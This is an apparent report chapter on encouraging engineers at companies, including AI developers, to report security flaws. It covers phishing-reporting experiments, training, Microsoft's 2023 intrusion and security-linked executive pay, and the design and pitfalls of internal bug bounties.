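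This is the closest the training experiments come to early vulnerability reporting, and it is encouraging. Staff reported promptly for more than a year, without payment, when reporting took a few seconds. But many people receive the same phishing email, while perhaps only one engineer knows about a stray copy of model weights. If that engineer has a 22% chance of reporting it, 78% of such flaws go unreported.

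Reporting a flaw is also harder than pressing a button, because the engineer may have to explain a technical problem and implicate a colleague, or admit a mistake. Among staff who fell for a test email and saw no training page, only 6% immediately reported it, although many of the others probably never realised what they had done. Lain and colleagues were unsure whether their results would apply to software companies.

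The two experiments by Lain's group also give a first indication of what encourages reporting. In the 15-month experiment, staff who learned that they had correctly reported a malicious email later reported more than those who received no confirmation. The analysis probably overstates this effect, because the group without confirmation included people who had only ever reported harmless emails. In the six-week experiment, the company promised about 1,440 employees a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a phishing email, but Lain and colleagues saw no benefit. This is some evidence against small prizes for an easy task, but much weaker evidence about larger rewards for days of work spent finding a flaw.

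### The case for training

Rozema and Davis found that a course teaching staff to use a "Report Phish" button did not significantly increase reporting, although supporters of training could argue that its main value is to teach people where and how to report. Afterwards, 9.7% of trained staff reported the test email, compared with 8.9% of untrained staff. An earlier poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?* by Rozema and Davis (2025), had reported that interactive training increased reporting by 37%. That analysis covered about 4,000 people, according to Rozema and Davis's abstract, and the effect was not significant in the full study.

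However, the untrained group had probably heard about the button before, since the company required most employees to take security training every year. Staff at UC San Diego Health also took an annual course, and the Swiss company trained people when they joined and every year afterwards. The experiments therefore measured the effect of extra training on people who had already had some. They do not show that a company could stop telling new engineers how to report a flaw, and I think a short explanation of how to report one is worth giving even if most of the rest of the course is not.

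Supporters also argue that some designs work better than others. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 test campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Of those who clicked on one test email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who had not clicked. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people. The researchers estimated that clicking and then seeing the training page also raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, perhaps because nothing bad had happened.

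This effect varied widely with the design of the page. With none of the features studied, the increase was 6.2 points. With an appeal to emotion or simple rules of thumb, plus an explicit request to report suspicious emails, it was 0.1 points. This was not a randomised trial, and each page went with a single test email, so differences between the emails may explain part of the result. Even at face value, the best pages almost eliminated the increase but did not make people who had clicked less likely to click again than if they had never clicked.

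### Training developers

Secure-coding training addresses vulnerabilities more directly, because developers introduce many of them. Weir, Becker and Blair (2022), in *Incorporating software security*, tested three workshops, lasting about five hours in total, with 88 developers in eight organisations. The developers first played a game in which they chose between security improvements of different costs and learned which attacks these would stop. They then discussed their own project, asking "Who might do what bad thing to whom?", and voted on which threats were most likely and most harmful. Finally, they worked out how dealing with those threats would benefit the business, to help them persuade product managers, who usually decide how a team spends its time.

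At an AI developer, the second exercise might lead a team to realise that a contractor could copy model weights from a test server. The third exercise would help the team argue for spending a week fixing the flaw.

The researchers interviewed some participants before the workshops and again about three months later. They rated each team's use of two practices, assessing threats and discussing security with product managers, on a scale from "no mention" to "established". They judged the workshops effective, especially when groups had little security expertise and when development team leaders ran the sessions. But they did not compare these teams with similar teams that had no workshops, and participants may have said what the interviewers hoped to hear. The ratings also required a lot of judgement. The two raters agreed only slightly in the first round, so they discussed their differences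 and rated the interviews again.

Most importantly, the researchers measured activity, and a team can discuss threats every week while shipping as many flaws as before. An earlier programme had a similar limit. Its six hours of workshops over three months targeted developers' motivation and awareness (Weir, Blair and colleagues, *Promoting Developer Security*). *Interventions for Software Security* (Weir, Blair and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of the programme in three organisations.

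Weir and colleagues describe other attempts that went badly. In one, a consultant staged an attack on a product and held a workshop for 37 people who worked on it. The results were discouraging, mainly because the consultant pointed out problems but offered few solutions. In another, developers learned about security flaws in their product but gave them little attention because they were under pressure to add features. In an experiment, student teams seemed to benefit from being taught standard solutions to common security problems, but the results were statistically inconclusive.

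A theory of behaviour that Larios-Vargas and colleagues used in their interviews with developers helps explain these failures. It holds that people act only if they have the ability, opportunity and motivation, and training mostly adds ability. An engineer who has learned to recognise an exposed credential still needs time to deal with it and a manager who accepts the delay. Microsoft combined training with time and management support in 2002, when it stopped work on Windows.

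### Security champions

A security champion might provide some of what a course leaves out. An engineer with a vague suspicion may be more willing to mention it to a champion on their own team than to file a formal report with a security team they have never met. A champion can also influence what colleagues expect of one another. In the surveys of employees, these expectations were closely linked to the intention to follow security rules.

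The workshops in eight organisations offer some indirect support for using security champions. The researchers trained one or two people from each organisation for an hour or two, and these people then ran the sessions themselves, much as a champion would. This suggests that insiders can lead useful discussions without being security experts, but it does not show that a permanent champion increases reporting or reduces flaws. The better results under team leaders also cast doubt on relying on volunteers, since a junior volunteer has less influence over how the team spends its time. A champion who gets no time or reward for the work may soon neglect it, and colleagues may leave security to the champion.

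### Training for AI-specific risks

None of these experiments tested training for AI-specific risks or for developers who use AI coding tools. Rozema and Davis left open whether training can prepare people for AI-written phishing emails, which lack the clumsy grammar that many courses teach staff to look for. Developers who use AI coding tools face a different task because they have to find flaws in code they did not write.

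An AI developer could test such training by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its engineers. It could plant 50 known flaws, such as an agent with too much access or AI-written code that exposes a password, in a test copy of its systems and compare how many each half reports. If the trained half reported 30 of the flaws and the other half 20, the company would have evidence that the training improved reporting, which a completion rate doesn't provide.

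## Tying executive pay and staff reviews to security

An engineer may report a flaw, but the manager who has to approve the repair may earn more by shipping on time. Some companies try to change this by tying part of their leaders' pay to security, or by asking about security in every employee's performance review. Microsoft has made the largest recent attempt among companies that also build AI, though security affects only a small part of its executives' pay. There is no good evidence yet that such incentives reduce breaches at any company.

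### The 2023 intrusion at Microsoft

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft's Exchange Online email service. They read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents for the US government, explained how this happened in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

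The hackers had a stolen signing key, which let them forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but postponed doing so because of technical difficulties. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. A second flaw made it work for business and government accounts as well, so the hackers could open almost any Exchange Online mailbox. Nine months after discovering the intrusion, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

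The State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written their own rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The rule had raised false alarms before, and the activity it flagged in June could have been normal, but the staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day. The rule depended on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service.

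The Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It noted that other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked, and that in 2021 Microsoft had let a compromised laptop from a newly acquired company connect to its network. Microsoft had also published a mistaken account of how the key was probably stolen. It admitted the mistake to the Board in November 2023 but did not correct the public version until March 2024. This delay may be the best evidence about culture, because managers chose to leave the account uncorrected, whereas even a careful company can lose a key through bad luck.

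A reward for reporting flaws would probably not have led Microsoft to retire the old key, because the company already planned to retire it and had failed to follow through. Managers decide how much priority such repairs get. The Board recommended that Microsoft's chief executive publish a plan with deadlines and hold senior officers accountable for carrying it out. It also suggested that the company consider postponing new features until security had substantially improved.

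### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft started a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. Charlie Bell, then the executive in charge of security, expanded it in May 2024 and promised in *Security above all else* that security would take priority over all other features. Bill Gates had told staff much the same in 2002, but Bell added that part of the senior leadership team's pay would depend on "our progress in meeting our security plans and milestones".

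The milestones fell into six areas, and many aimed for complete coverage. For example, Microsoft wanted every user account to have a login method that resists phishing and all security logs to be kept for at least two years. It also planned to store signing keys in special hardware and replace the keys automatically, which would have directly addressed the problem with the 2023 key. Senior leaders would review progress every week, and the board would review it every quarter.

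Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress in June 2024 that one third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus would depend on security, starting with the financial year that began that July. Microsoft also made security a required item in every employee's performance review and told staff that it could affect their promotions, pay rises and bonuses.

The security item in staff reviews may encourage early reporting more than executives' bonuses do, because it applies to the engineers who are likely to see a flaw first. An engineer who spends two days tracing an unexplained copy of model weights can list that work as an achievement. But an employee can also list a completed training course, and a manager with 15 reviews to write may accept it. The item is likely to change behaviour only if managers sometimes give good marks for reporting that delayed a project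 and poor marks for ignoring a known risk.

### What Microsoft paid

Listed companies describe their executives' pay in a proxy statement, a document they send to shareholders before the annual meeting. Microsoft's statement for the financial year that ended in June 2025 lets readers work out how much of chief executive Satya Nadella's pay depended on security.

| Part of Nadella's pay | Target amount | What it depended on |
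|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | Fixed |
| Bonus: financial results | $5.25 million | Revenue and operating income |
| Bonus: security | $0.75 million | The directors' assessment |
| Bonus: products, customers and culture | $1.5 million | The directors' assessment |
| Shares | $50 million | Revenue growth in four areas, and returns to shareholders compared with other large companies |

Security therefore accounted for 1.25% of a target of $60 million. The directors could score it from zero to 200% and chose 140%, which was worth about $1.05 million of Nadella's $9.56 million bonus. If they had scored it zero, his bonus would still have been about $8.5 million.

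The number of shares in the share award can fall by a quarter or rise by half, depending on how Microsoft's returns to shareholders compare with those of other companies over three years. At a constant share price, the award could be worth anywhere from $37.5 million to $75 million, a range 25 times that of the security item. Microsoft's *2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) lists security first among the company's three priorities, but none of the measures that determine the share award concerns security directly.

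The other top executives had a slightly larger share of their pay at stake. Half of their bonus depended on the directors' assessment, compared with 30% of Nadella's. For the finance chief, Amy Hood, a third of that half comes to about $420,000, or 1.8% of her target pay of $23 million.

It is also unclear how badly an executive would have to do to lose money. All five executives in the statement scored at least 140% on the assessed part of their bonuses, and an executive who expects about that score every year has no financial reason to try harder. Microsoft published a separate security score only for Nadella. To justify it, the directors cited a security effort equivalent to 34,000 full-time engineers, progress in all six areas of the programme, work with European governments, and help for more than 700 rural hospitals in the US. These are mostly activities rather than evidence that attackers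 found it harder to get in, and the hospital programme has little to do with Microsoft's own security.

Microsoft's directors cut Nadella's 2024 bonus from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million after he asked them to reduce it to reflect his personal accountability for security. They made this cut by judging events afterwards, and it was more than three times the full range of the security item in 2025. His total pay for 2024 still rose by 63% to $79.1 million because of his share awards.

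*Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Nadella's total pay fell by about 6% to $90.6 million in the financial year that ended in June 2026. It linked his lower cash bonus to a 5% fall in revenue from Xbox content. A Microsoft manager reading the article would learn that weak video game sales reduced the chief executive's pay, but not whether security affected it.

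### Progress reports and later attacks

Microsoft has done a lot of security work since 2023. Bell reported that by May 2024 the company had removed 730,000 internal applications that were out of date or did not meet its new standards. It had also made a second proof of identity at login the default in more than a million of its own tenants, the separate environments where staff build and test software. In April 2025 Microsoft reported that five of the programme's 28 objectives were nearly complete and that it had made significant progress on another 11.

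Much of this probably made Microsoft harder to attack, because an abandoned application can give a hacker an unmonitored way in. However, Microsoft chose the objectives and judged its own progress. The number of applications removed also doesn't measure how many were dangerous.

Then, in July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers that customers ran themselves. They broke into hundreds of organisations, including the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. A researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in May and won $100,000. The reward had brought Microsoft an early report of a serious flaw, but the fixes it released on 8 July were incomplete, and attackers found ways around them.

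The SharePoint attacks do not prove that the new pay terms failed. Engineers wrote much of SharePoint's code long before 2024, and the terms had applied for only a year. Microsoft's products are also such attractive targets that even a much safer Microsoft would suffer some serious attacks. The directors' score of 140% covered the year to 30 June, and most of the damage came just after that.

The progress on the 28 objectives also does not prove that the terms worked. The Review Board had publicly criticised Microsoft, Congress had questioned its president, and government customers had reason to consider other suppliers. Any of these could have persuaded executives to assign thousands of engineers to security, even without a bonus worth 1% or 2% of their pay. A fair test would need many companies that adopted such terms at different times, and a measure of security that did not come from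 the companies.

### Equifax and other companies

The American credit-reporting company Equifax adopted a harsher version. In 2017, attackers stole personal data on about 147 million people through a flaw that already had a fix available. Equifax paid its senior leaders no bonus for that year. In 2018 it added a security measure to its annual bonus plan that could reduce an employee's bonus but never increase it.

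A penalty of this kind treats security as a basic duty and reaches many more people than Microsoft's leadership bonuses do, but it could discourage reporting if the target counts known flaws. Suppose a team loses part of its bonus when it has more than ten overdue repairs at the end of the year. An engineer who finds an eleventh in December costs every colleague money by reporting it, and can avoid this by waiting until January. A company could remove this problem by measuring how quickly the team repairs flaws once someone reports them, and not counting recent reports against the team.

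Equifax's record since 2018 is no better a test of security-linked pay than Microsoft's, because the company also replaced its leaders and spent heavily on new technology after the breach. Few companies suffer two breaches of that size, with or without security-linked bonuses.

Many US companies base bonuses partly on non-financial goals. Hodgson and Jones, in *What Companies Reward*, analysed the pay plans of listed American companies for the Conference Board, a business research group. In 2025, just over half of the companies used both financial and non-financial goals in annual bonuses, with the non-financial goals typically making up 25% to 30% of the bonus. A little over two fifths used only financial goals. Non-financial goals were much rarer in long-term share awards, which are usually the largest part of a chief executive's pay.

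Non-financial goals include workplace safety, customer service and staffing, so the share of companies with a security goal must be smaller, probably much smaller. Hodgson and Jones list cybersecurity among several areas in which companies are investing, and expect that some boards may therefore test new goals for risk controls. This suggests that security goals are not yet a normal part of executive pay.

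Even a company that adopts a security goal may tie little pay to it. If bonuses are 20% of an executive's pay and non-financial goals determine 20% of the bonus, those goals together determine 4% of pay. If security is one of four equally weighted non-financial goals, it determines 1%. Raising the non-financial share of the bonus to 30%, the typical figure for the largest companies, increases security's share of pay to only 1.5%.

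A company can show executives that security matters by tying even a small part of their pay to it. An executive who has to explain a poor security score to the board may care more about the embarrassment than the money. Microsoft's weekly reviews may have had more influence than its bonuses for the same reason. But if the message matters more than the money, a company might get much of the benefit from regular reviews alone.

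### Research on pay and breaches

Kwon and colleagues, who found fewer breaches at companies with an IT executive in the top team, also found that higher salaries for those executives were associated with a lower likelihood of a breach. The gap in bonuses and shares between IT executives and the rest of the top team was also related to breaches.

The salary result is awkward for supporters of security bonuses, because a salary does not change with performance. A high salary may attract more capable people, or give the IT executive more standing when colleagues want to launch a product too soon. It may also just be a sign of a well-run company. The study covered pay in general, not bonuses tied to security goals, so it offers little guidance on what Microsoft did.

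Other researchers have examined what happens to executives after a breach. In *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms* (2021), Kamiya, Kang and colleagues studied attacks on listed American companies. They found that share prices fell after attacks that exposed customers' financial information, and they found some evidence that companies then cut their chief executives' bonuses. In *The Impact of Information Security Breach Incidents on CIO Turnover* (2019), Banker and Feng found that chief information officers were 72% more likely to leave after breaches caused by weaknesses in the company's systems. They found no such increase after breaches caused by fraud or human error.

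Boards therefore punish executives for some breaches, and they seem to distinguish between failures that a technical leader could have prevented and those that were harder to control. Neither study tested whether executives who expect this punishment protect their companies better. Expecting it could also lead them to investigate or disclose less.

### Paying for work or for luck

Pay consultants have made a serious case against tying executive pay to security goals. Yores, Georgeson and Huddleston, in *Incentive Compensation and Cybersecurity*, asked whether boards should "pay employees for non-events or penalize for the inevitable". Some attacks will succeed against well-prepared companies, and a company with poor security may go years without a serious breach. The cost of an attack can also emerge years after the company has calculated the bonus. They argued that directors should wait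 for an incident, examine how well executives had prepared and responded, and then decide whether to reduce their pay.

Luck makes it hard to reward executives for preventing breaches. Suppose a careful executive faces a 10% chance of a serious breach each year and a careless one faces 20%. A $1 million bonus for avoiding a breach would go to the careful executive nine years in ten and to the careless one eight years in ten. On average, being careful would earn an executive only $100,000 more a year, a tenth of the bonus. An executive who has a breach could also gain up to $1 million by keeping it quiet.

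Paying for completed work avoids much of this problem. If a careful executive has a 95% chance of finishing an agreed set of improvements and a careless one has a 30% chance, the same bonus makes care worth $650,000 a year. The executive also loses nothing by disclosing a breach. Bell's announcement took this approach, tying pay to plans and milestones, although the directors' later assessment was looser than his wording implied.

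Rewarding milestones answers the consultants' objection to paying for non-events, but the directors have to choose the right work in advance, and executives may neglect whatever is left off the list (the multitask problem). If Microsoft had set milestones in 2022, it might have rewarded executives for finishing dozens of useful projects while the 2016 key remained in use. Milestones are also easier to meet when the people who earn the bonus help choose them.

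Yores and colleagues also argued that executives already have enough at stake because they own so many shares. This argument is stronger at Microsoft than it might seem, because if a breach reduced the share price by 2%, a $50 million holding would lose $1 million, about as much as Nadella earned from the security item in 2025. But the share price reflects only the harm that investors expect the company to suffer. If criminals used a stolen model to attack hospitals, much of the harm would fall on people who own no shares in the developer.

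Judging afterwards also has weaknesses. Yores and colleagues acknowledged that boards are reluctant to use their discretion, and Nadella himself requested his 2024 reduction. Many companies can also claw back, or recover, money they have already paid an executive. Microsoft's clawback policy covers corrected financial accounts and serious legal or compliance violations that an executive committed, knew about or deliberately ignored, so a breach caused by ordinary neglect might not qualify.

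When an AI developer ties executive pay to security, the biggest weakness is that directors cannot take account of a theft they don't know about. A hospital learns within hours that criminals have encrypted its records, but a state that copies model weights has good reason to hide the theft, and years may pass before anyone discovers it. By then the executives responsible may have collected several bonuses and left. AI developers therefore have more reason than most companies to base pay on security work they can check in advance, and to keep the power to reduce pay later if something goes wrong.

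A developer could make such a goal hard to fake by testing the result. Suppose the goal requires a complete list of the servers that hold model weights. An independent team could place 20 harmless dummy copies on servers where weights should not be, at unannounced times during the year, and base the leaders' bonus on how many the company found and removed within a day. Engineers who reported a dummy copy would then be helping their managers earn the bonus, whereas under a plan that penalised known flaws, the same report could reduce their managers' pay.

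## Why rewarding found flaws may help or backfire

Companies can also pay the engineers who report flaws, rather than their managers. Such internal bounties may increase reporting, because people usually do more of what earns them money. But reporting takes engineers' time and sometimes loses them goodwill, and a reward for finding flaws can draw effort away from preventing them. Theory and experiments in other settings suggest that a small cash prize may do little, or even backfire, where reporting is slow and risky.

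### The engineer's decision

An engineer who has noticed a flaw gains by reporting it when:

reward + recognition > time spent + expected blame

Expected blame is the chance that managers or colleagues will hold the report against the engineer, multiplied by what that would cost the engineer. In an invented example, a company pays $500 for a valid report. Documenting the flaw takes an unpaid weekend, which the engineer values at $600, and the engineer has a 10% chance of being blamed and losing $3,000 in bonuses. The engineer places no value on recognition.

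| Company's policy | Reward | Time | Expected blame | Engineer's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | $500 | $600 | $300 | −$400 |
| Reward and no blame | $500 | $600 | $0 | −$100 |
| Reward and paid time | $500 | $0 | $300 | +$200 |
| Reward, paid time and no blame | $500 | $0 | $0 | +$500 |
| Paid time and no blame, but no reward | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Paid time and protection from blame turn the engineer's $400 loss into a $500 gain at the same reward. Without those changes, the company would have to raise the reward above $900 for the engineer to gain by reporting. The changes are almost enough on their own, because an engineer who loses nothing by reporting needs only thanks to benefit.

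A reward may also have the least effect on the most important reports. An engineer who has to expose a senior colleague's mistake might face a 50% chance of the same blame. Reporting would then cost the engineer $2,100, so a $500 reward would not be enough. The same $500 would still attract reports of minor flaws that embarrass nobody.

Deciding to search for new flaws is different from deciding to report a known one. If ten hours of searching have a one in five chance of turning up a flaw, a $500 reward is worth $10 an hour on average, and few engineers at an AI developer would give up an evening for that. A modest internal bounty is therefore more likely to get staff to report flaws they already know about than to search for new ones, unless the company also sets aside working hours for the search.

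### The multitask problem

Engineers have to find flaws and avoid creating them, but a company can count only the flaws they find, not the ones they avoid creating. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when an employer can reward only the task it can measure.

In a simplified version of their model, an engineer spends *f* hours finding flaws and *c* hours on careful work that prevents them. The company pays a salary *s* plus a reward *r* for each hour's worth of findings. *C* is the personal cost of working, which depends on the total number of hours. The engineer chooses *f* and *c* to get the most from:

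*s* + *r* × *f* − *C*(*f* + *c*)

An hour of finding is as tiring as an hour of care, but only finding earns *r*. If *r* is above zero, however small, the engineer does better by moving every hour from care to finding, and *c* falls to zero. If *r* is zero, the engineer has no reason to prefer either task and will divide the time as the manager asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed that people on a fixed salary willingly do a certain amount of work, so they keep working without the reward. They proved that when the unmeasured task is essential, the best reward for the measured one is zero.

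Another invented example shows how misleading the count of reports can then become. An engineer has ten hours to prevent or find flaws in code that would contain 12 without any care. An hour of care prevents one flaw, while an hour of searching finds half a flaw.

| | Hours of care | Hours of searching | Flaws prevented | Flaws found | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary only | 8 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
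| Salary and reward | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7 |

Managers see five times as many reports, while the code contains more than twice as many undiscovered flaws.

Real engineers are unlikely to abandon care completely, because many take pride in their code and colleagues review it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also covers tasks that compete only partly. If the company can measure findings accurately, the best reward for an hour of finding is:

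value of an hour of finding − (hours of care displaced × value of an hour of care)

Suppose an hour spent looking for flaws is worth $100 to the company and an hour spent writing code carefully is worth $150. If each extra hour of looking for flaws displaces half an hour of careful work, the best reward is $25 an hour. If it displaces 40 minutes, the best reward is zero. But looking for flaws might also teach engineers to write better code, in which case it would add to careful work and the best reward would be above $100 an hour. The case for an internal bounty depends heavily on the size and direction of this effect, and there seems to be no good measurement of it among engineers at AI developers.

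Holmstrom and Milgrom recommended splitting jobs so that one worker earns strong rewards for tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. An AI developer could pay a dedicated team of testers for each flaw they find and keep the engineers who build its systems on salary. *Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011) presents a later model in which companies also narrow jobs to stop workers from concentrating on the well-paid tasks, but have less reason to do so when workers' moral standards already motivate them.

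Splitting jobs works less well for flaws that only a builder knows about, such as a stray copy of model weights. Builders still need a reason to report the flaws they come across, but recognition and protection from blame may be enough.

A company could also reduce the rewards that compete with security. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer can encourage one task by paying less for the worker's other tasks. A developer that pays large bonuses for launching on schedule might get more careful work by shrinking those bonuses than by adding a bounty. Or it could try to measure and reward prevention, as in the experiment with students.

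### Ways to game a reward

Staff can also collect rewards without making anything safer. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave students the answers to a state test in order to improve her own performance rating. An engineer could collect rewards in at least four similar ways.

| Trick | Example | Design that counters it |
|---|---|---|
| Planting a flaw | An engineer leaves a password in the code and reports it a month later | Pay nothing for flaws in one's own code |
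| Tipping off a colleague | The engineer tells a friend where the password is, and they share the reward | Divide each reward among the whole team |
| Splitting a flaw | The engineer reports one missing permission check as five flaws on five pages | Pay once for each repair |
| Holding a flaw back | The engineer waits until a flaw reaches customers and earns a higher reward | Pay the higher rate before launch too |

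If rewards exclude flaws in people's own code, an engineer who copied model weights to an ordinary server would earn nothing for reporting it. Paying for such reports would be reckless, so the company has to rely on a just culture instead.

Pluralsight, an online training company, kept its prize for reporting flaws small because its security team worried about people "writing horrible code, reporting it, fixing their own bugs" and collecting a reward. Staff could earn a commemorative coin that cost the company about $5, limited to one per quarter and one in each category. Few people would risk their job by planting flaws for so small a prize. The quarterly limit could have encouraged staff to delay reporting a second flaw until the next quarter, so the team told them to report it immediately and take an IOU for the coin.

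Team rewards make collusion less profitable, but they also reduce each person's reward for honest work. If a team of eight splits a $500 reward equally, each member gets about $63, and two who plant a flaw together get $125 between them. Planting a flaw also becomes riskier because teammates may object. *Security Incentivization* found no obvious planting by the student teams, which shared their bonuses equally, but subtle gaming would have been hard to detect.

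*Incentive-Based Software Security* (Rass and Pinzger, 2023) proposes paying developers for verified fixes. The company lists the threats to its software and the tests that would show each one has been dealt with, then pays developers whose changes pass them. A formula divides the money according to each person's contribution. If two developers could fix one flaw only by working together and a third fixed another flaw alone, the first two would each get a quarter of the money and the third would get half.

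Paying only when a flaw is repaired removes the gain from splitting it into several reports. But Rass and Pinzger pointed out that a developer could argue for postponing security work and later do it alone to collect the whole reward. They suggested announcing the payments to the team so that colleagues would notice. They did not test whether this works, and it would not expose a developer who had never mentioned the flaw. Paying only on repair also makes honest reporters wait for their reward until other people fix the flaw. A company could avoid some of these problems by paying half the reward when reviewers confirm the flaw and half when engineers repair it.

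Holding back a flaw is the hardest trick to catch, because only the engineer knows when they noticed it. KnowBe4, which sells security training, encourages staff to report simulated phishing emails quickly by offering a bonus that starts at 8,640 points and shrinks every second until it reaches zero after 72 hours. This works because the company sent the email and knows when it arrived. With a real flaw, the company may know only when the faulty code was written, and a reward that shrank from that date would penalise someone who had just discovered an old flaw.

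Competition between finders probably does more to discourage waiting. If a flaw earns $500 today and $1,000 in three months, waiting pays only if the chance that nobody else reports it first is above 50%. That chance falls as more colleagues and automated scanners examine the same code. But competition does little to discourage waiting when only one person can see the flaw.

Staff can also exaggerate how serious a flaw is. Dynatrace, a software company that ran an internal bounty, found that rating each flaw to set the reward raised a fairness problem, because employees with a strong security background were better at arguing for the worst case. Publishing a fixed amount for each type of flaw would limit this, but some rewards would then be too high or too low.

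### Paying people who already care

Many engineers report flaws because they think it is right, which the simple model leaves out. Paying people to do something can weaken their own reasons for doing it, an effect called crowding out. If this effect is strong enough, a reward can reduce reporting even when nobody games it.

The psychologist Edward Deci found this effect in 1971 when he asked students to solve puzzles in three sessions. He paid one group a dollar per puzzle in the second session only. In the third, those students spent less of their free time on the puzzles than they had in the first, while students who were never paid spent slightly more. The groups were small, so this experiment alone is weak evidence. In another experiment, Deci praised students instead of paying them, and they stayed more interested than students who received no praise.

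The size of the payment also matters. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), students in Israel received a fixed 60 shekels (about $17) for answering IQ test questions, and some also received a payment for each correct answer. Students paid about 3 cents per correct answer did worse than those paid nothing extra. Those paid about 29 or 86 cents did best, with almost identical scores at the two rates.

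Gneezy and Rustichini favoured the explanation that people treat the payment as a signal of what the task is for (Dessi and Rustichini, 2011). Students who received only the fixed fee could assume that it already covered doing their best. Those offered 3 cents per answer would infer that good answers were an extra, and not a very valuable one. An engineer could interpret a $20 gift card for reporting a serious flaw in the same way.

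Adding the engineer's own motivation to the decision model shows how a small reward could reduce reporting. In an invented example, reporting a flaw takes $600 worth of an engineer's time, and the engineer values doing the right thing at $700, so the engineer reports without a reward. A $50 voucher then makes reporting feel like a poorly paid chore and lowers the value of doing the right thing to $400. The total benefit is now $450, so the engineer stays silent. With the same loss of motivation, a $500 reward would bring the total to $900, and the engineer would report again.

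If paying employees to report flaws backfires, withdrawing the payment may not undo the damage. In *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), Israeli day-care centres introduced a fine for parents who collected their children late. Lateness rose significantly during the 12 weeks the fine applied, compared with the four weeks before it, apparently because parents came to see the fine as the price of a service. Lateness did not fall when the fine ended. The study tested a fine on customers rather than a reward for employees, so it applies only loosely to engineers, but it is still a reason to be cautious about launching an internal bounty as a short trial.

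Rewards may be more likely to crowd out engineers' own motivation at an AI developer than at an ordinary software firm, since some engineers join AI developers because they worry about what AI could do. *Don't pay the highly motivated too much* (Dorner and Lancsar, 2023) tested whether payment is more likely to crowd out motivation when people already have a lot of it. But an engineer who cares about safety in general may have little enthusiasm for documenting a badly configured server, in which case a reward would have little motivation to crowd out.

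The evidence on whether praise works better than cash is mixed. According to O'Reilly's *Building a New Feedback Loop by Starting a Bug-Bounty Program*, the online marketplace Etsy was surprised to find that recognition often motivated outside researchers more than money did. But outsiders can use public credit to find work, whereas an engineer on staff already has a job and may prefer not to be known for exposing colleagues' mistakes. Burda and colleagues (2024) noted that earlier research had also linked reporting to telling people what came of their reports, which is even cheaper than public credit.

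*Improving Phishing Reporting Using Security Gamification* (Jensen, Wright and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence on the other side. It describes three experiments in a simulated workplace and concludes that carefully set external incentives are more likely than intrinsic rewards to improve phishing reporting. Naming people publicly, with rewards and punishments, gave the best balance between accurate and widespread reporting, but displaying the incentives publicly could also produce more false alarms. Punishing wrong reports may be tolerable for fake emails, but it would be a mistake for vulnerabilities, because an honest engineer often cannot be sure that a suspicion is correct.

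Praise is therefore the safer choice for flaws that engineers come across in their normal work, especially if the security team tells them what it did about the report. Cash makes more sense for long, deliberate searches that nobody would do out of goodwill, and the IQ experiment suggests that the amount should be large enough to take seriously.

### What an early report is worth

People who argue for early reporting often say that late repairs cost up to 100 times more than early ones. Synopsys, a software company, wrote that fixing a flaw found during implementation costs six times as much as fixing one found during design, and credited the figure to the Systems Sciences Institute at IBM. In a popular textbook version, a repair costs 1 unit during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release.

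These figures are poorly sourced. In *Rubric*, an online note, the researcher Laurent Bossavit traced the textbook version to 1981 course notes from an IBM institute that trained the company's employees and was not a research body. Any project data behind the notes would be at least that old. *Diseased disciplines*, an essay about a misquoted chart of repair costs, found that the chart's creator had earlier admitted to not recording repair times accurately and using averages from other studies instead.

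In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation of the claim to a 1981 book by the software engineer Barry Boehm or related works. The book drew on large projects from the 1970s, when programmers still used punch cards. They then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers logged their working time by the minute. The table shows the median time to resolve a defect, meaning any mistake in the product and not only a security flaw.

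| Defect introduced during | Resolved at the earliest review | Resolved during system testing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Design | 11 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Coding | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |

Only one of the increases was statistically significant. Defects introduced during planning took three times as long to resolve during early testing of the code as at the first review, far below a 100-fold increase.

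However, the data stop before release, and the figure of 100 applies to repairs after release. Menzies and colleagues replied that the older studies had reported huge increases well before release, so their own data should have shown the same pattern. This is a fair answer to those studies, but it does not show what repairs cost after release. The projects were also mostly short, about a quarter of the defects were in documentation, and every team used the same disciplined process with frequent reviews.

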